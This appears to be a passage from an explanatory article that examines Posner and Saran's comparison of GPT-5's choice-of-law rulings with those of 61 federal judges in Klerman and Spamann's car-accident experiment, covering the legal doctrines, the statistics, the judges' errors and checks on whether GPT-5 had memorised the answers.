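If the law drives their decisions, judges should apply the law of the state where the accident happened when they sit in Wyoming, and the law of the common domicile when they sit in South Dakota. It should not matter whether Rodgers is a paramedic or a drug dealer.

If the judges decide based on sympathy, they would choose Nebraska law when Parker is the more sympathetic party, so that she receives full compensation, and Kansas law when Rodgers is, so that he pays less. The locations of the court and the accident would not affect their choice.

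The law and sympathy predict the same decision in four of the eight conditions. For example, if the court is in Wyoming, the crash happened in Kansas and Rodgers is the sympathetic party, a judge who chooses Kansas law could be following the place-of-accident rule or feeling sorry for Rodgers. If Parker is the sympathetic party, the rule still favors Kansas law but sympathy favors Nebraska law, so the decision better shows which of the two the judge followed.

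Klerman and Spamann also tested whether the law has more influence under a rule than under a standard. If it does, changing the legally correct answer should shift decisions more in Wyoming than in South Dakota.

The researchers pre-registered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the results. This matters in a study with several factors, because a researcher who chooses the comparisons afterwards can usually find one that looks impressive.

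### What Klerman and Spamann concluded

Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that the law matters or that rules constrain judges more than standards do. They found no evidence of a sympathy effect.

In Wyoming, 10 of the 13 judges gave the designated answer, compared with 22 of the 48 in South Dakota. The Wyoming group was so small that even a large difference could easily be due to chance.

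Posner and Saran reproduce the statistical tests. In Wyoming, the share of judges who chose Kansas law was 48 percentage points higher when the rule required it than when the rule required Nebraska law. If the law had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time (p = 0.14). In South Dakota, the share who chose Kansas law was about ten points lower when the standard pointed to Kansas, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.76). The test of whether the law had more influence in Wyoming than in South Dakota gave p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

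The small number of judges also limits what the study can show about sympathy. In Wyoming, three of the six judges who saw a sympathetic Rodgers chose the law that helped him, compared with one of the seven who saw a sympathetic Parker. The sympathy hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is much too uncertain to support a conclusion (p = 0.17). Among the South Dakota judges, the figures were 7 of 24 and 8 of 24, with no sign of an effect. The lack of evidence for a sympathy effect is therefore more convincing for South Dakota than for Wyoming.

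Klerman and Spamann became more cautious as they revised the paper. In the abstract of their August 2019 draft, they reported weak evidence that the law had an effect but "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more than standards. They kept that contrast in the January 2021 revision. In the published abstract, they reported "at best weak evidence" for both claims, which better fits a p-value of 0.06. All three abstracts describe 61 judges, so the change does not seem to come from new data.

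They also left a finding out of the published abstract. In 2019 they had written that, unexpectedly, judges were more likely to choose the law that fully compensated the injured plaintiff. In 2021 they wrote that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. Researchers have good reason to be careful with a pattern they did not predict, because a large set of comparisons often contains a striking pattern by chance.

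However, in their 2023 summary for a conflict-of-laws blog, they still reported some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. This at least agrees with what Klerman found in real accident cases.

In the same summary, they wrote that the rule "may constrain more" than the standard, but that judges were less predictable than they had expected even under seemingly clear rules. They were also somewhat surprised that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the accident site. A general preference for that law would produce this pattern, and would also make judges appear to follow the law more often under Wyoming's doctrine. The higher law-following rate there may therefore have had little to do with the doctrine being a rule.

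## How did GPT-5's decisions compare with the judges'?

GPT-5 gave the designated answer in all 25 runs of every condition, while the share of judges who gave it ranged from 18% in one condition to 100% in two others. The judges' average was 52% if every judge is weighted equally and 61% if every condition is weighted equally.

### How GPT-5 took the test

Posner and Saran sent the case to GPT-5 through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to a model. Each request started with a system prompt, a short instruction that sets the model's role. It began "You are a federal district judge reviewing an automobile accident case" and told GPT-5 to determine which state's law applied to the damages.

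The second part contained the judges' file and ended with a request for a decision and one paragraph of reasons. Unlike GPT-4o in the war crimes study, GPT-5 received the full materials in a single pass. It also had no time limit.

Posner and Saran gave each of the 25 runs in a condition a different seed, a number that sets the starting point for a program's random choices. Using different seeds gives the model a chance to answer differently each time. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation page, repeating a request with the same seed should return the same result, but the company does not guarantee this and has since deprecated the feature.

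The temperature determines how random those choices are. An LLM writes one token at a time, first calculating a probability for every token that could come next. At a temperature of 1.0, it picks each token with exactly the probability it calculated. Lower temperatures make it pick the most likely token more often, and higher ones make it pick less likely tokens more often.

Suppose a model is about to write the name of a state and gives "Kansas" a probability of 90% and "Nebraska" 10%. It would write "Nebraska" in about one run in ten at a temperature of 1.0, one in 80 at 0.5, and one in four at 2.0. This example is simplified, because GPT-5 works through many intermediate steps before it answers, each with some randomness.

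Posner and Saran could not change the temperature, because GPT-5 accepts only the default of 1.0. A post in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message that a request for 0.2 produces. The consistency of GPT-5's answers is more informative at 1.0 than it would be at a lower temperature. Near zero, a model that only slightly preferred Kansas would still answer "Kansas" almost every time, but at 1.0 it would probably have given a mixture of answers.

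### Results by court, accident and sympathy

The table shows how often the judges and GPT-5 gave the designated answer, first overall and then for each factor in the experiment.

| Decisions | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |
| Court in Wyoming (rule) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| Court in South Dakota (standard) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Accident in Kansas | 19 of 30 (63%) | 100 of 100 |
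| Accident in Nebraska | 13 of 31 (42%) | 100 of 100 |
| Parker more sympathetic | 14 of 31 (45%) | 100 of 100 |
| Rodgers more sympathetic | 18 of 30 (60%) | 100 of 100 |

The 48-point gap between the judges and GPT-5 is too large to be due to sampling error, since with 61 judges the margin of error around 52% is about 13 percentage points either way. Posner and Saran also found statistically significant gaps in each of the two courts and for each accident location.

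GPT-5 switched completely between the two doctrines. In Wyoming, it chose Kansas law in all 50 runs with a Kansas accident and in none of the 50 with a Nebraska accident. In South Dakota, it did the reverse.

The judges did 31 points better under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran describe this difference as not statistically significant, but in their article's regression it falls just inside the usual threshold for significance. Because the result is so close to that threshold and one of the groups had only 13 judges, it is suggestive at most.

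The judges also gave the designated answer more often when the accident happened in Kansas, which is odd because neither doctrine is harder to apply to a Kansas accident. This difference was not significant either. Posner and Saran attribute it to the design of the experiment and to the judges' possible dislike of the damages cap. Both explanations bear on whether the judges were really wrong.

The last two rows of the table show that the judges gave the designated answer more often when Rodgers was the sympathetic party. This does not mean they favoured him, because the designated answer helped him in half of those conditions and hurt him in the other half.

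Judges chose Kansas law, which would have saved Rodgers money, slightly more often when he was the likeable party (10 of 30 cases, or 33%) than when Parker was (9 of 31, or 29%). Of the 61 judges, 32 chose the law that helped the more sympathetic party, coincidentally the same number that gave the designated answer. GPT-5 chose the law that helped the more sympathetic party in 100 of its 200 runs, which is what following the designated law every time would produce.

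### Results in each condition

Posner and Saran report the gap between GPT-5 and the judges in each of the eight conditions. GPT-5 scored 100% in all of them, so the judges' rate in each is 100% minus the gap. These rates match the counts in the article's appendix.

| Court | Accident in | More sympathetic party | Designated answer | Judges who gave it | Gap to GPT-5 | p-value | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
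| Wyoming | Kansas | Parker | Kansas | 1 of 3 (33%) | 67 points | 0.01 | 1.91 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Rodgers | Kansas | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Parker | Nebraska | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Rodgers | Nebraska | 3 of 4 (75%) | 25 points | 0.13 | 1.05 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Parker | Nebraska | 7 of 13 (54%) | 46 points | < 0.01 | 1.49 |
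| South Dakota | Kansas | Rodgers | Nebraska | 9 of 12 (75%) | 25 points | 0.03 | 1.05 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Parker | Kansas | 2 of 11 (18%) | 82 points | < 0.01 | 2.26 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Rodgers | Kansas | 4 of 12 (33%) | 67 points | < 0.01 | 1.91 |

Five of the eight gaps are statistically significant: all four in South Dakota, and the one in Wyoming where the accident happened in Kansas and Parker was more sympathetic.

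GPT-5 scored 100% in every condition, so the judges could at best match it. They did worst in three of the four conditions where the designated answer was Kansas. They matched GPT-5 in the fourth, but only two judges saw that version.

The p-values come from Boschloo's test, which compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome and works well with small groups. It refines Fisher's exact test, an older method that is easier to follow. In the Wyoming condition with a Nebraska accident and a sympathetic Rodgers, one of the four judges answered wrongly and none of the 25 GPT-5 runs did. If judges and GPT-5 were equally likely to err, the chance that the one wrong answer came from a judge would be 4 in 29, or about 14%. This calculation follows Fisher's method, which treats the total number of wrong answers as fixed in advance. Without that assumption, Boschloo's test gives 13%.

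The corresponding South Dakota condition, with a Kansas accident and a sympathetic Rodgers, has the same 25-point gap, but here three of the 12 judges gave the wrong answer. By the same reasoning, all three wrong answers would come from judges by chance only about 3% of the time, so this gap, unlike the Wyoming one, is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The p-value depends on the number of judges as well as the size of the gap. Cohen's h measures only the size, and by convention values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. It gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%, where the same number of points can matter more. For example, an increase from 75% to 100% eliminates every error and has an h of 1.05, while an increase from 50% to 75% only halves the errors and has an h of 0.52.

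By that convention, every gap in the table except the two zeros is large. But Cohen's h can give a false sense of precision in the Wyoming conditions, where the largest gap (h = 1.91) comes from two of three judges choosing Nebraska law. As with GPT-4o, the p-values partly reflect how stable a single model is.

### Why the judges have two averages

The first average gives each judge equal weight. Across the eight conditions, 32 of the 61 judges (1 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 7 + 9 + 2 + 4) gave the designated answer, or 52%.

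The second average gives each condition equal weight, however many judges it had. The eight percentages add up to about 489, so their average is about 61%. Posner and Saran use this figure in their regression.

A school with one class of 5 pupils and another of 45 would face the same choice. If all 5 pupils in the small class and 20 in the large class pass an exam, half of the school's pupils have passed, but the average of the two classes' pass rates is 72%.

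The judges' rate was 77% in Wyoming and about 45% in South Dakota. The average is 61% if both states count equally, but it is lower if each judge counts equally, because only 13 of the 61 judges sat in Wyoming.

The 61% figure is also more sensitive to a single judge's decision. In the Wyoming condition with only two judges, each judge accounts for half of one-eighth of the average, or just over six percentage points. If one of them had chosen Nebraska law, the 61% would have fallen to 55%, and the 52% to 51%.

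The natural figure for describing what these 61 people did is 52%. There is a good case for using 61% when comparing them with GPT-5, because GPT-5 had the same number of runs in each condition. GPT-5 is far ahead with either figure, by 48 points with the first and 39 with the second.

Posner and Saran mix the two methods when they write that the judges applied the law of the accident state 66% of the time, although it was correct in only 21% of cases. The 66% weights each condition equally, but the 21% weights each judge equally, since 13 of the 61 sat in Wyoming. If each judge is weighted equally, the judges applied that law 59% of the time and it was correct in 21% of cases. If each condition is weighted equally, the figures are 66% and 50%. The judges applied that law too often by either method, but with conditions weighted equally, the gap is much smaller than the article's comparison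 implies.

### What the regression adds

Klerman and Spamann had used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to the judges' decisions. Posner and Saran ran the same regression with GPT-5's decisions added, for a total of 261 decisions.

The researchers coded each designated answer as +1 and any other answer as −1. They coded the factors the same way, with South Dakota as +1 and Wyoming as −1, for example. A group that was always right would average +1, one that was always wrong would average −1, and one that was right half the time would average zero.

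The judges' average across the conditions was 0.22, which is equivalent to the 61% law-following rate, because scoring 61% of decisions +1 and 39% −1 gives an average of 0.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.52, or law-following rates of 46% to 76%, so even this more favorable average is consistent with deciding by coin toss.

The regression then adjusts this average for each factor. The forum coefficient for the judges was −0.32, which lowers their average in South Dakota to 0.22 − 0.32 = −0.10, or 45% correct. Wyoming is coded −1, which flips the coefficient's sign and raises their average there to 0.22 + 0.32 = 0.54, or 77% correct. The regression has similar terms for the accident location, the sympathetic party and every combination of factors.

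GPT-5 has its own set of terms, which measure how it differed from the judges. The first is 0.78, which added to the judges' 0.22 gives 1, a perfect score. Each of the others cancels the matching coefficient for the judges. For example, the forum term is +0.32 for GPT-5 and −0.32 for the judges, and the sympathy term is −0.19 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for the judges. The terms cancel because GPT-5 always gave the designated answer, so no factor could have changed its law-following rate. The cancellation follows from the perfect score and is not additional evidence for it.

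The version of the regression that predicts who chose Kansas law is more informative. It codes an accident in Nebraska as +1 and one in Kansas as −1. Multiplying this code by the forum's code gives +1 when Kansas law is the designated answer and −1 when Nebraska law is. The coefficient on the product therefore measures how strongly the designated law influenced the choice between the two states' laws.

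For the judges, this coefficient was 0.22, meaning they were 22 percentage points more likely to choose Kansas law when it was the designated answer than when it wasn't. The confidence interval includes zero, which fits Klerman and Spamann's cautious conclusion. For GPT-5, the coefficient was 1, so the designated law fully explained its choices.

GPT-5's terms also cancel the judges' in the other versions of the regression, as Posner and Saran write, except for one term in each. In the version that predicts Kansas law, the exception is the product of forum and accident location, where GPT-5's 0.78 adds to the judges' 0.22. If that term had cancelled too, GPT-5's choices would have been unrelated to the law.

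### What they wrote

Posner and Saran reproduce two one-paragraph explanations, one by a judge and one by GPT-5, for the same condition. In that condition, the court sat in South Dakota, the accident happened in Kansas, both friends lived in Nebraska, and Rodgers was the more sympathetic party. The judge and GPT-5 both chose Nebraska law, which was the designated answer and the worse result for Rodgers.

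The judge began by noting that a federal court in South Dakota must apply that state's choice-of-law doctrine. The defendant had "mentioned only in passing" *Burhenn*, a South Dakota wrongful death case, but the judge then used it against him because the court in that case had focused on where the parties' relationship was centred. Next, the judge cited a Restatement comment that favours the law of the parties' common domicile if the trip began there and they meant to return. Parker and Rodgers had set out from Nebraska and were going back, so the judge concluded that their relationship was centred there.

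GPT-5 reached the same answer through different reasoning. It cited *Klaxon* as the reason South Dakota's doctrine applied, and classified damages as a "loss-distribution" issue, one about who bears the cost of an injury rather than how people ought to drive. It then relied on the Restatement's comment about damages and on *Chambers* and *Selle*.

GPT-5 also answered more of the opposing side's points than the judge did. It explained that Rodgers's move to South Dakota after the accident made no difference, and that the crash and injury in Kansas did not by themselves settle the damages question. It dismissed *Peters*, the Hawaii case, as "distinguishable and not controlling" without explaining how it differed, which a losing party might have found unsatisfying. The judge did not discuss *Peters*, but described the facts of the trip more fully.

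Neither of them mentioned the personal details that made Rodgers more likeable than Parker, or the effect of the cap on her award. Posner and Saran report that the explanations typically left out the personal details, and that most did not discuss the cap's effect either.

It would be hard to tell from this published pair alone which writer was the better lawyer. Both chose the designated law, so the pair doesn't illustrate the mistakes that some other judges made. Posner and Saran read the rest of the explanations themselves and judged GPT-5's to be clear, accurate and well written in every run. They considered most of the judges' explanations reasonable too, given the time limit.

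The explanations are weaker evidence of how the judges or GPT-5 decided. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner, in his April 2026 lecture, said of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". The same doubt applies to people, since the judges in the war crimes appeal never wrote about the defendant's character even though it seems to have affected their votes. GPT-5's decisions are better evidence that sympathy did not sway it. For each combination of court and accident location, it chose the same state's law in all 25 runs with a sympathetic Parker and all 25 with a sympathetic Rodgers.

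## Did the judges get the law wrong?

Some judges clearly got the law wrong, but for nearly half of those who missed the designated answer, the published material shows no plain mistake. Of the 29 judges who missed it, 26 were applying South Dakota's most-significant-relationship standard. Most of the gap between the judges and GPT-5 therefore depends on whether that standard allowed only one correct answer.

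### Did South Dakota law have one answer?

The Restatement's contacts are tied in Parker's case. But a judge is supposed to weigh them by their importance to the issue, in light of seven broader principles, which include the policies of the states involved, the parties' justified expectations, and the certainty of the result. The comment that favours the common domicile uses cautious wording, such as "it would seem" and "likely".

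The two South Dakota precedents in the file make the answer clearer. In *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter, Inc* (1992), a South Dakota Supreme Court case, a group was travelling by bus from Sioux Falls to a tae kwon do tournament in Arkansas. Early in the trip, the driver handed out candy to the children. At a stop in Missouri, Charlotte Chambers fell on the steps of the bus and broke her ankle, and she blamed a discarded piece of candy. Under Missouri law, any fault of her own would have reduced her damages in proportion, but under South Dakota law she would get nothing if her negligence was more than slight.

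The court applied South Dakota law. It reasoned that laws of this kind affect only how much an injured person recovers, not how people behave, and that the parties feel the economic effect where they live. It called the place of the fall "merely fortuitous". A damages cap doesn't regulate how people drive either, so the same reasoning favours the law of Parker and Rodgers's home state.

In *Selle v. Pierce* (1993), a letter accused a member of a Nebraska state committee of dishonesty in monitoring a planned radioactive waste site. The South Dakota Supreme Court applied Nebraska law because the dispute was about his work on that committee. Posner and Saran write that *Chambers* and *Selle* adopted the Restatement's comment about damages. Both results are consistent with the comment, but neither opinion cites it.

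A lawyer arguing for the law of the accident state could point out that both cases were easier than Parker's. In *Chambers*, the court traced the injury mainly to the candy, which the driver handed out before the bus reached Missouri. In *Selle*, the author apparently wrote and posted his letter in Nebraska, where both men lived. In each case, the court concluded that the parties' home state had all the important contacts. Rodgers, by contrast, both drove carelessly and injured Parker in the accident state, where neither of them lived.

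The South Dakota Supreme Court also warned in *Selle* against turning a related presumption into a "rigid rule". That presumption was about whether people's reputations are centred where they live, so the warning does not directly apply to car accidents. Still, the court examined the other contacts instead of stopping at domicile.

On the other side, footnote 10 of *Chambers* lists decisions from other states that applied the law of the parties' home state, including some about car accidents. In one of them, Mississippi's Supreme Court applied Mississippi law to Mississippi residents who were hurt in Louisiana. The judges in the experiment had the full text of *Chambers*, but they may not have had time to read the footnote.

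### How much does *Peters* help?

The best authority for applying the law of the state where the accident happened was the Hawaii Supreme Court's decision in *Peters v. Peters* (1981). A New York woman had sued her husband over a crash on their holiday in Hawaii, mainly to collect the insurance money. New York allowed such suits between spouses but Hawaii did not, and the court applied Hawaii law.

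The court reasoned that insurers write policies for Hawaiian rental cars with Hawaiian law in mind, because the cars can't leave the islands. More claims by visitors would also raise premiums for residents. This reasoning gives some support to a judge who thought the insurer of Parker and Rodgers's rental car would have expected the law of the accident state to apply.

But *Peters* is a weak precedent for a court in South Dakota. The Hawaii Supreme Court was protecting its own state's residents and courts, while South Dakota had no such stake in a crash in Kansas or Nebraska. A car rented in Kansas, unlike one rented in Hawaii, can easily be driven to another state such as Nebraska. The Hawaii court also acknowledged that its decision departed from the Restatement's usual answer for suits between family members. In *Chambers*, the South Dakota Supreme Court listed *Peters* as an example of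 a competing method, which it declined to adopt.

That competing method allows a court to consider which state has the better law. Posner and Saran argue that the materials in the file allow this in South Dakota too, and the court in *Chambers* did mention that judges can consider it under the Restatement's broader principles. But later in the opinion, the court wrote that judges should not use choice of law to apply the "better" law of a state with no interest in the matter. A judge who wanted to avoid the Kansas cap could cite the first passage but would have to address the second.

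In both *Chambers* and *Selle*, the court chose the law that was less generous to the plaintiff, which should also have made such a judge hesitate.

### Two readings of the standard

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much freedom the Restatement gives judges. Southerland, in *A Plea for the Proper Use of the Second Restatement of Conflict* (2002), reports the common complaint that the Restatement lets a court justify almost any result. He thinks the complaint is only partly true, and that the Restatement is fairly precise when judges use it as its designer intended.

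His opening example closely resembles Parker's case. Two friends from Tallahassee drive to a concert in Atlanta, and on the way home the driver hits a tree just before the Florida border. Georgia law allows a passenger to recover only if the driver was grossly negligent, while in Florida ordinary negligence is enough. Under the place-of-accident rule, the passenger gets nothing. But Georgia's law exists mainly to protect Georgian drivers and their insurers, and none are involved. Scholars call this a false conflict because only Florida has a reason to want its law applied.

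The same analysis suggests that Kansas has little reason to cap what one Nebraskan pays another, even if they crashed in Kansas. Reppy, writing in a symposium on the Restatement, notes that many courts apply the law of the parties' common domicile whenever the issue is who bears a loss rather than how people should behave. He thinks those courts added this step to the Restatement and that it is inconsistent with the Restatement's foundations. GPT-5 took the same step in its published explanation when it called damages a "loss-distribution" issue.

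Klerman and Spamann's view that common domicile has "morphed into a rule" in South Dakota therefore fits what many courts do. Posner and Saran base their doubts more on the standard's wording, which allows exceptions. They add that if the standard allows both answers, the gap between the judges and the language models may be smaller than it looks.

The designated answer is the better reading of South Dakota law, mainly because the reasoning in *Chambers* applies directly to a damages cap. But it is a prediction about how a court would weigh the contacts in a case that differs from both precedents. A judge who understood this and still chose the law of the accident state made a debatable decision rather than an obvious mistake.

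### The judge who chose Kansas

Posner and Saran quote one opinion at length to show what a reasonable departure might look like. The judge sat in South Dakota, the accident happened in Kansas, and the two friends, Parker and Rodgers, had lived in Nebraska. The judge applied Kansas law because the car had been rented in Kansas, Parker had received all her treatment there, and some inherited property was there. Kansas hospitals would presumably want to recover their costs, and the friends had no special relationship such as marriage. The judge found their shared domicile "trivial" compared with all this.

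Much of this is ordinary legal argument, and the comment on damages does give extra weight to a special relationship. The judge was clearly not trying to help Parker, since Kansas law cut her award by two-thirds.

But the opinion also contains a mistake. The judge suggested that Rodgers's time in Nebraska might have been "fluid" and "accidental" because he had been in prison. According to the file, both friends had lived in Nebraska all their lives, and Posner and Saran list the judge's suggestion as a factual error in their appendix. The judge also counted Rodgers's later move as evidence against a common domicile, although the move was irrelevant. Even the article's example of reasonable disagreement is therefore partly based on a misreading.

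### Do rules constrain more, or do judges prefer the accident state?

The judges followed the law more often in Wyoming. This may be because rules constrain judges more, as the traditional view holds, but it could also be because the judges simply preferred the law of the state where the accident happened. We can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right.

With each condition weighted equally, judges applied the law of the accident state 77% of the time in Wyoming, where doing so followed the doctrine, and 55% of the time in South Dakota, where it did not, for an average of 66%. They therefore followed the law 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% of the time in South Dakota. The rule's apparent advantage is this difference of 32 percentage points.

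If judges ignored the doctrine and applied the law of the accident state in 66% of cases wherever they sat, they would score 66% in Wyoming and 34% in South Dakota, also a 32-point difference.

These figures had to match. Let *w* be the share of judges who apply the law of the accident state in Wyoming, and *s* the share who do so in South Dakota.

- The rule's advantage in law-following is *w* − (1 − *s*) = *w* + *s* − 1.
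- The average share applying the law of the accident state is (*w* + *s*)/2, and the share applying the other state's law is 1 − (*w* + *s*)/2. The difference between them is also *w* + *s* − 1.

The two effects therefore have the same size (0.32) and equally wide confidence intervals in the regression. Adding more judges would make the estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between the explanations.

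Judges may prefer the accident state's law out of habit. Southerland counted eleven states that still used the place-of-injury approach for accidents and other civil wrongs, and federal judges in those states have to apply it. The approach is also simpler, and someone who has just read a long description of a crash in Kansas may need a good reason to apply another state's law.

### Avoiding the cap

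The judges also seem to have disliked the damages cap. They applied it in 19 of 61 cases (31%), although the designated law required it in 28 (46%). Posner and Saran call this cap aversion and distinguish it from sympathy, since a judge may dislike Parker and still believe that anyone with such severe injuries deserves full compensation.

This view would not be unusual, because fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on non-economic damages. It would also fit the bias towards plaintiffs that Klerman found in real vehicle accident cases.

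Judges followed the law about 76% of the time when it gave Parker full compensation and 46% when it required the cap, based on an equally weighted average of the conditions in Posner and Saran's published table. The regression gives a matching estimate of −0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.01. Because the interval just includes zero, the result narrowly misses statistical significance, and Posner and Saran do not claim to have proved a bias toward Parker.

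A simpler calculation makes the evidence look stronger. If all 61 judges had tossed coins, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 19 would occur in only about one in 200 experiments. But this calculation doesn't account for the researchers' not having predicted the pattern. Cap aversion is a plausible explanation with moderate support.

Posner and Saran also argue that judges avoided the cap more under South Dakota's standard, which gave them more freedom. Their evidence is that judges applied the cap 17 percentage points less often than the law required in South Dakota, compared with 8 points in Wyoming. But judges applied it in 31% of cases in both states (15 of 48 in South Dakota and 4 of 13 in Wyoming). The gaps differ only because a larger share of the South Dakota judges received versions of the case that called for the cap.

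A fairer test includes only judges who should have applied the cap. Three of five did so in Wyoming and six of 23 in South Dakota. This supports Posner and Saran's argument, but the Wyoming group has only five judges. A preference for the law of the accident state would again produce the same difference, since in Wyoming that law was the one with the cap.

The designated law, a preference for the accident state's law, and a dislike of the cap may have influenced the judges. The table shows which state's law each influence would favour and how many judges chose Nebraska's law, calculated from the published counts.

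| Court | Accident in | Designated law | Accident-state preference | Cap aversion | Judges who chose Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska | Nebraska | Nebraska | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas | Kansas | Nebraska | 2 of 5 (40%) |

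The judges chose Nebraska most often when all three influences favoured it, less often when two did, and least often when only one did. In the regression, the estimated effects are 32 percentage points for the accident state, 30 for the cap and 22 for the designated law. All three estimates are imprecise, and only the first is statistically significant. Even so, the pattern suggests that the judges were not simply guessing, although their overall score of 52% is close to what guessing would produce. The law may have influenced them about as much as the accident state and the cap each did, and those two often favoured the opposite result.

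### Wyoming alone

Wyoming's rule is much clearer than South Dakota's, so looking only at Wyoming avoids the dispute over South Dakota's standard. In the Wyoming Supreme Court's *Courtney C. Boutelle* (2014), a woman sued her brother over a crash in Montana on the way home from a hockey game. Both lived in Wyoming. Her claim was too late under Montana's three-year time limit but not under Wyoming's four-year limit, so she asked the court to use the Restatement's approach. The court refused, repeated that the law of the place of the wrong governs, and held that her claim was too late. The decision depended on a statute about time limits, but the facts show how little weight Wyoming gives to the parties' shared home.

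The place-of-accident rule also covers the amount of damages. In *Horowitz v. Schneider National, Inc.* (1989), Wyoming's federal district court explained that under this rule, the same state's law governs both the right to recover and the measure of damages.

Of the 13 Wyoming judges, 10 (77%) followed this rule, compared with all 100 of GPT-5's runs. This gap of 23 percentage points, in the half of the study where the designated answer is easiest to defend, is about half of the overall gap. With only 13 judges, the 95% confidence interval for their rate is roughly 46% to 95%.

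All three Wyoming judges who departed from the rule chose the law that helped the more sympathetic party. Two gave a sympathetic Parker full compensation, and one applied the cap for a sympathetic Rodgers. A legal realist would expect this, but it is weak evidence. Seven of the 13 judges had a version of the case in which a departure would help the sympathetic party, so three random departures would all have come from that group about 12% of the time.

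The two judges who helped Parker also gave a legal reason. Both cited the public policy exception, which lets a court refuse to apply another state's law if it conflicts with the fundamental policies of the court's own state. Southerland describes this exception as one of the traditional "escape devices" that courts used when the place-of-accident rule led to a result they considered unjust.

States that recognise the exception can keep it narrow. In *Raskin v. Allison*, a Kansas court said it requires a "strong public policy", one that is thoroughly established and has united public support. Wyoming may have such a policy on damages caps, since Article 10 of its constitution forbids laws that limit damages for injury or death. Whether or not the two judges had this in mind, a Wyoming court could take their argument seriously. That would leave one Wyoming departure without an obvious legal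 defence.

### Misreading the file

Many of the departures in South Dakota happened because the judge got the parties' domicile wrong. Posner and Saran read the explanations of all 26 judges who departed from the designated answer there. Fourteen of them wrote that Parker and Rodgers lived in different states, because they looked at where Rodgers lived after he moved. One wrote that the parties' domicile "does not help" because they lived in Kansas and South Dakota.

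If later moves counted, a driver could change the size of an award by moving before the lawsuit. A judge who mistakenly counts a later move loses the main reason for applying the law of the common domicile. The accident state then looks like the natural choice because the injury and the conduct happened there.

This is a clear error, however flexible one thinks the standard is. But it may not always have changed the outcome, since some of these judges might have chosen the accident state anyway.

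Judges who disliked the cap may also have been more likely to overlook the error, because people tend to check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion. Nine of 23 judges made the error and departed from the law when this gave Parker full compensation, compared with 5 of 25 when it reduced her award. But a difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the tables leave out any judges who misdated the domicile but still gave the designated answer.

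None of the 17 South Dakota judges who gave Parker full compensation against the designated law mentioned the cap in their reasons, though aversion to it may still have influenced them. Of the nine who departed from the law in the opposite direction, only one mentioned the cap, and that judge thought the difference between the two awards was "not enormous".

The 50-minute limit and the lack of clerks and colleagues made misreadings more likely. In a real case, a clerk would probably have caught the mistake about domicile, and the losing side's lawyer would have had a strong reason to point it out.

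The experiment therefore compares GPT-5 with judges working alone and in a hurry, so it probably overstates how often judges make such mistakes in court. Better working conditions would have less effect on a judge's considered view that the cap was unfair or that the accident state's law ought to apply.

### How much of the gap is clear error?

The 29 departures make up the whole 48-point gap, since each of the 61 judges accounts for about 1.6 percentage points. The table divides the departures using the counts in Posner and Saran's appendix.

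| Departures from the designated answer | Judges | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, wrong date for the parties' domicile | 14 | 23 points |
| South Dakota, other | 12 | 20 points |
| Wyoming, public policy exception | 2 | 3 points |
| Wyoming, other | 1 | 2 points |

The 14 judges who misdated the domicile made a clear error. Posner and Saran also found two other factual mistakes among the South Dakota departures, including one about Rodgers's time in prison. Judges already among the 14 may have made these mistakes, so they add between zero and two judges to the count. The Wyoming judge who departed from the rule without invoking the exception probably made a clear error too.

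Between 14 and 17 judges clearly erred, which accounts for 23 to 28 points of the 48-point gap. The other 12 to 15 may also have been wrong, but the published material doesn't show it. Most of them were applying a standard that leaves some room for disagreement, and the two in Wyoming relied on a recognised exception to the rule.

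## How far can GPT-5's perfect score be trusted?

The perfect score is strong evidence that GPT-5 handles this one accident case reliably, but weak evidence about other cases. Posner and Saran checked for and found no sign that GPT-5 had memorised the answers or that a different instruction would change them. However, all 200 runs used one invented dispute, and some other models scored only 50% on it. Researchers have also found that language models answer harder or vaguer legal questions much less consistently.

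### Could GPT-5 have memorised the answers?

An LLM's training text may include the questions and answers from a test that researchers later give it, a problem known as contamination. The LLM could then get full marks without understanding the subject, like a pupil who had found the exam and its marking scheme online.

GPT-5 could have seen the designated answers in training, because Klerman and Spamann's article, which sets them out, had been online for three years when OpenAI released the model. Posner and Saran therefore gave GPT-5 all the experimental materials and asked it several times which academic paper or project they came from. It never identified the article, and more than once it confidently named Cass Sunstein, a well-known American law professor who did not write it.

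This makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out. An LLM can pick up an answer from its training text without being able to name the source, just as people often remember a fact but forget where they read it.

The article would have added little in Wyoming, because the file already contained the place-of-accident rule. It could have mattered more in South Dakota. Klerman and Spamann argue that common domicile is almost a rule, and a model trained on that argument might apply the standard more rigidly than the file alone requires. A new case with different states and precedents would be a better test, because a memorised answer would not help.

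Posner and Saran also worried that GPT-5's training text might have included the Kansas Supreme Court's 2019 decision to strike down the cap, which came after Klerman and Spamann wrote the file. They made three checks:

- They gave the model the file and asked whether Kansas caps non-economic damages. It answered every time that Kansas does.
- They gave it the opening of the 2019 decision and asked it to continue the passage. It consistently failed.
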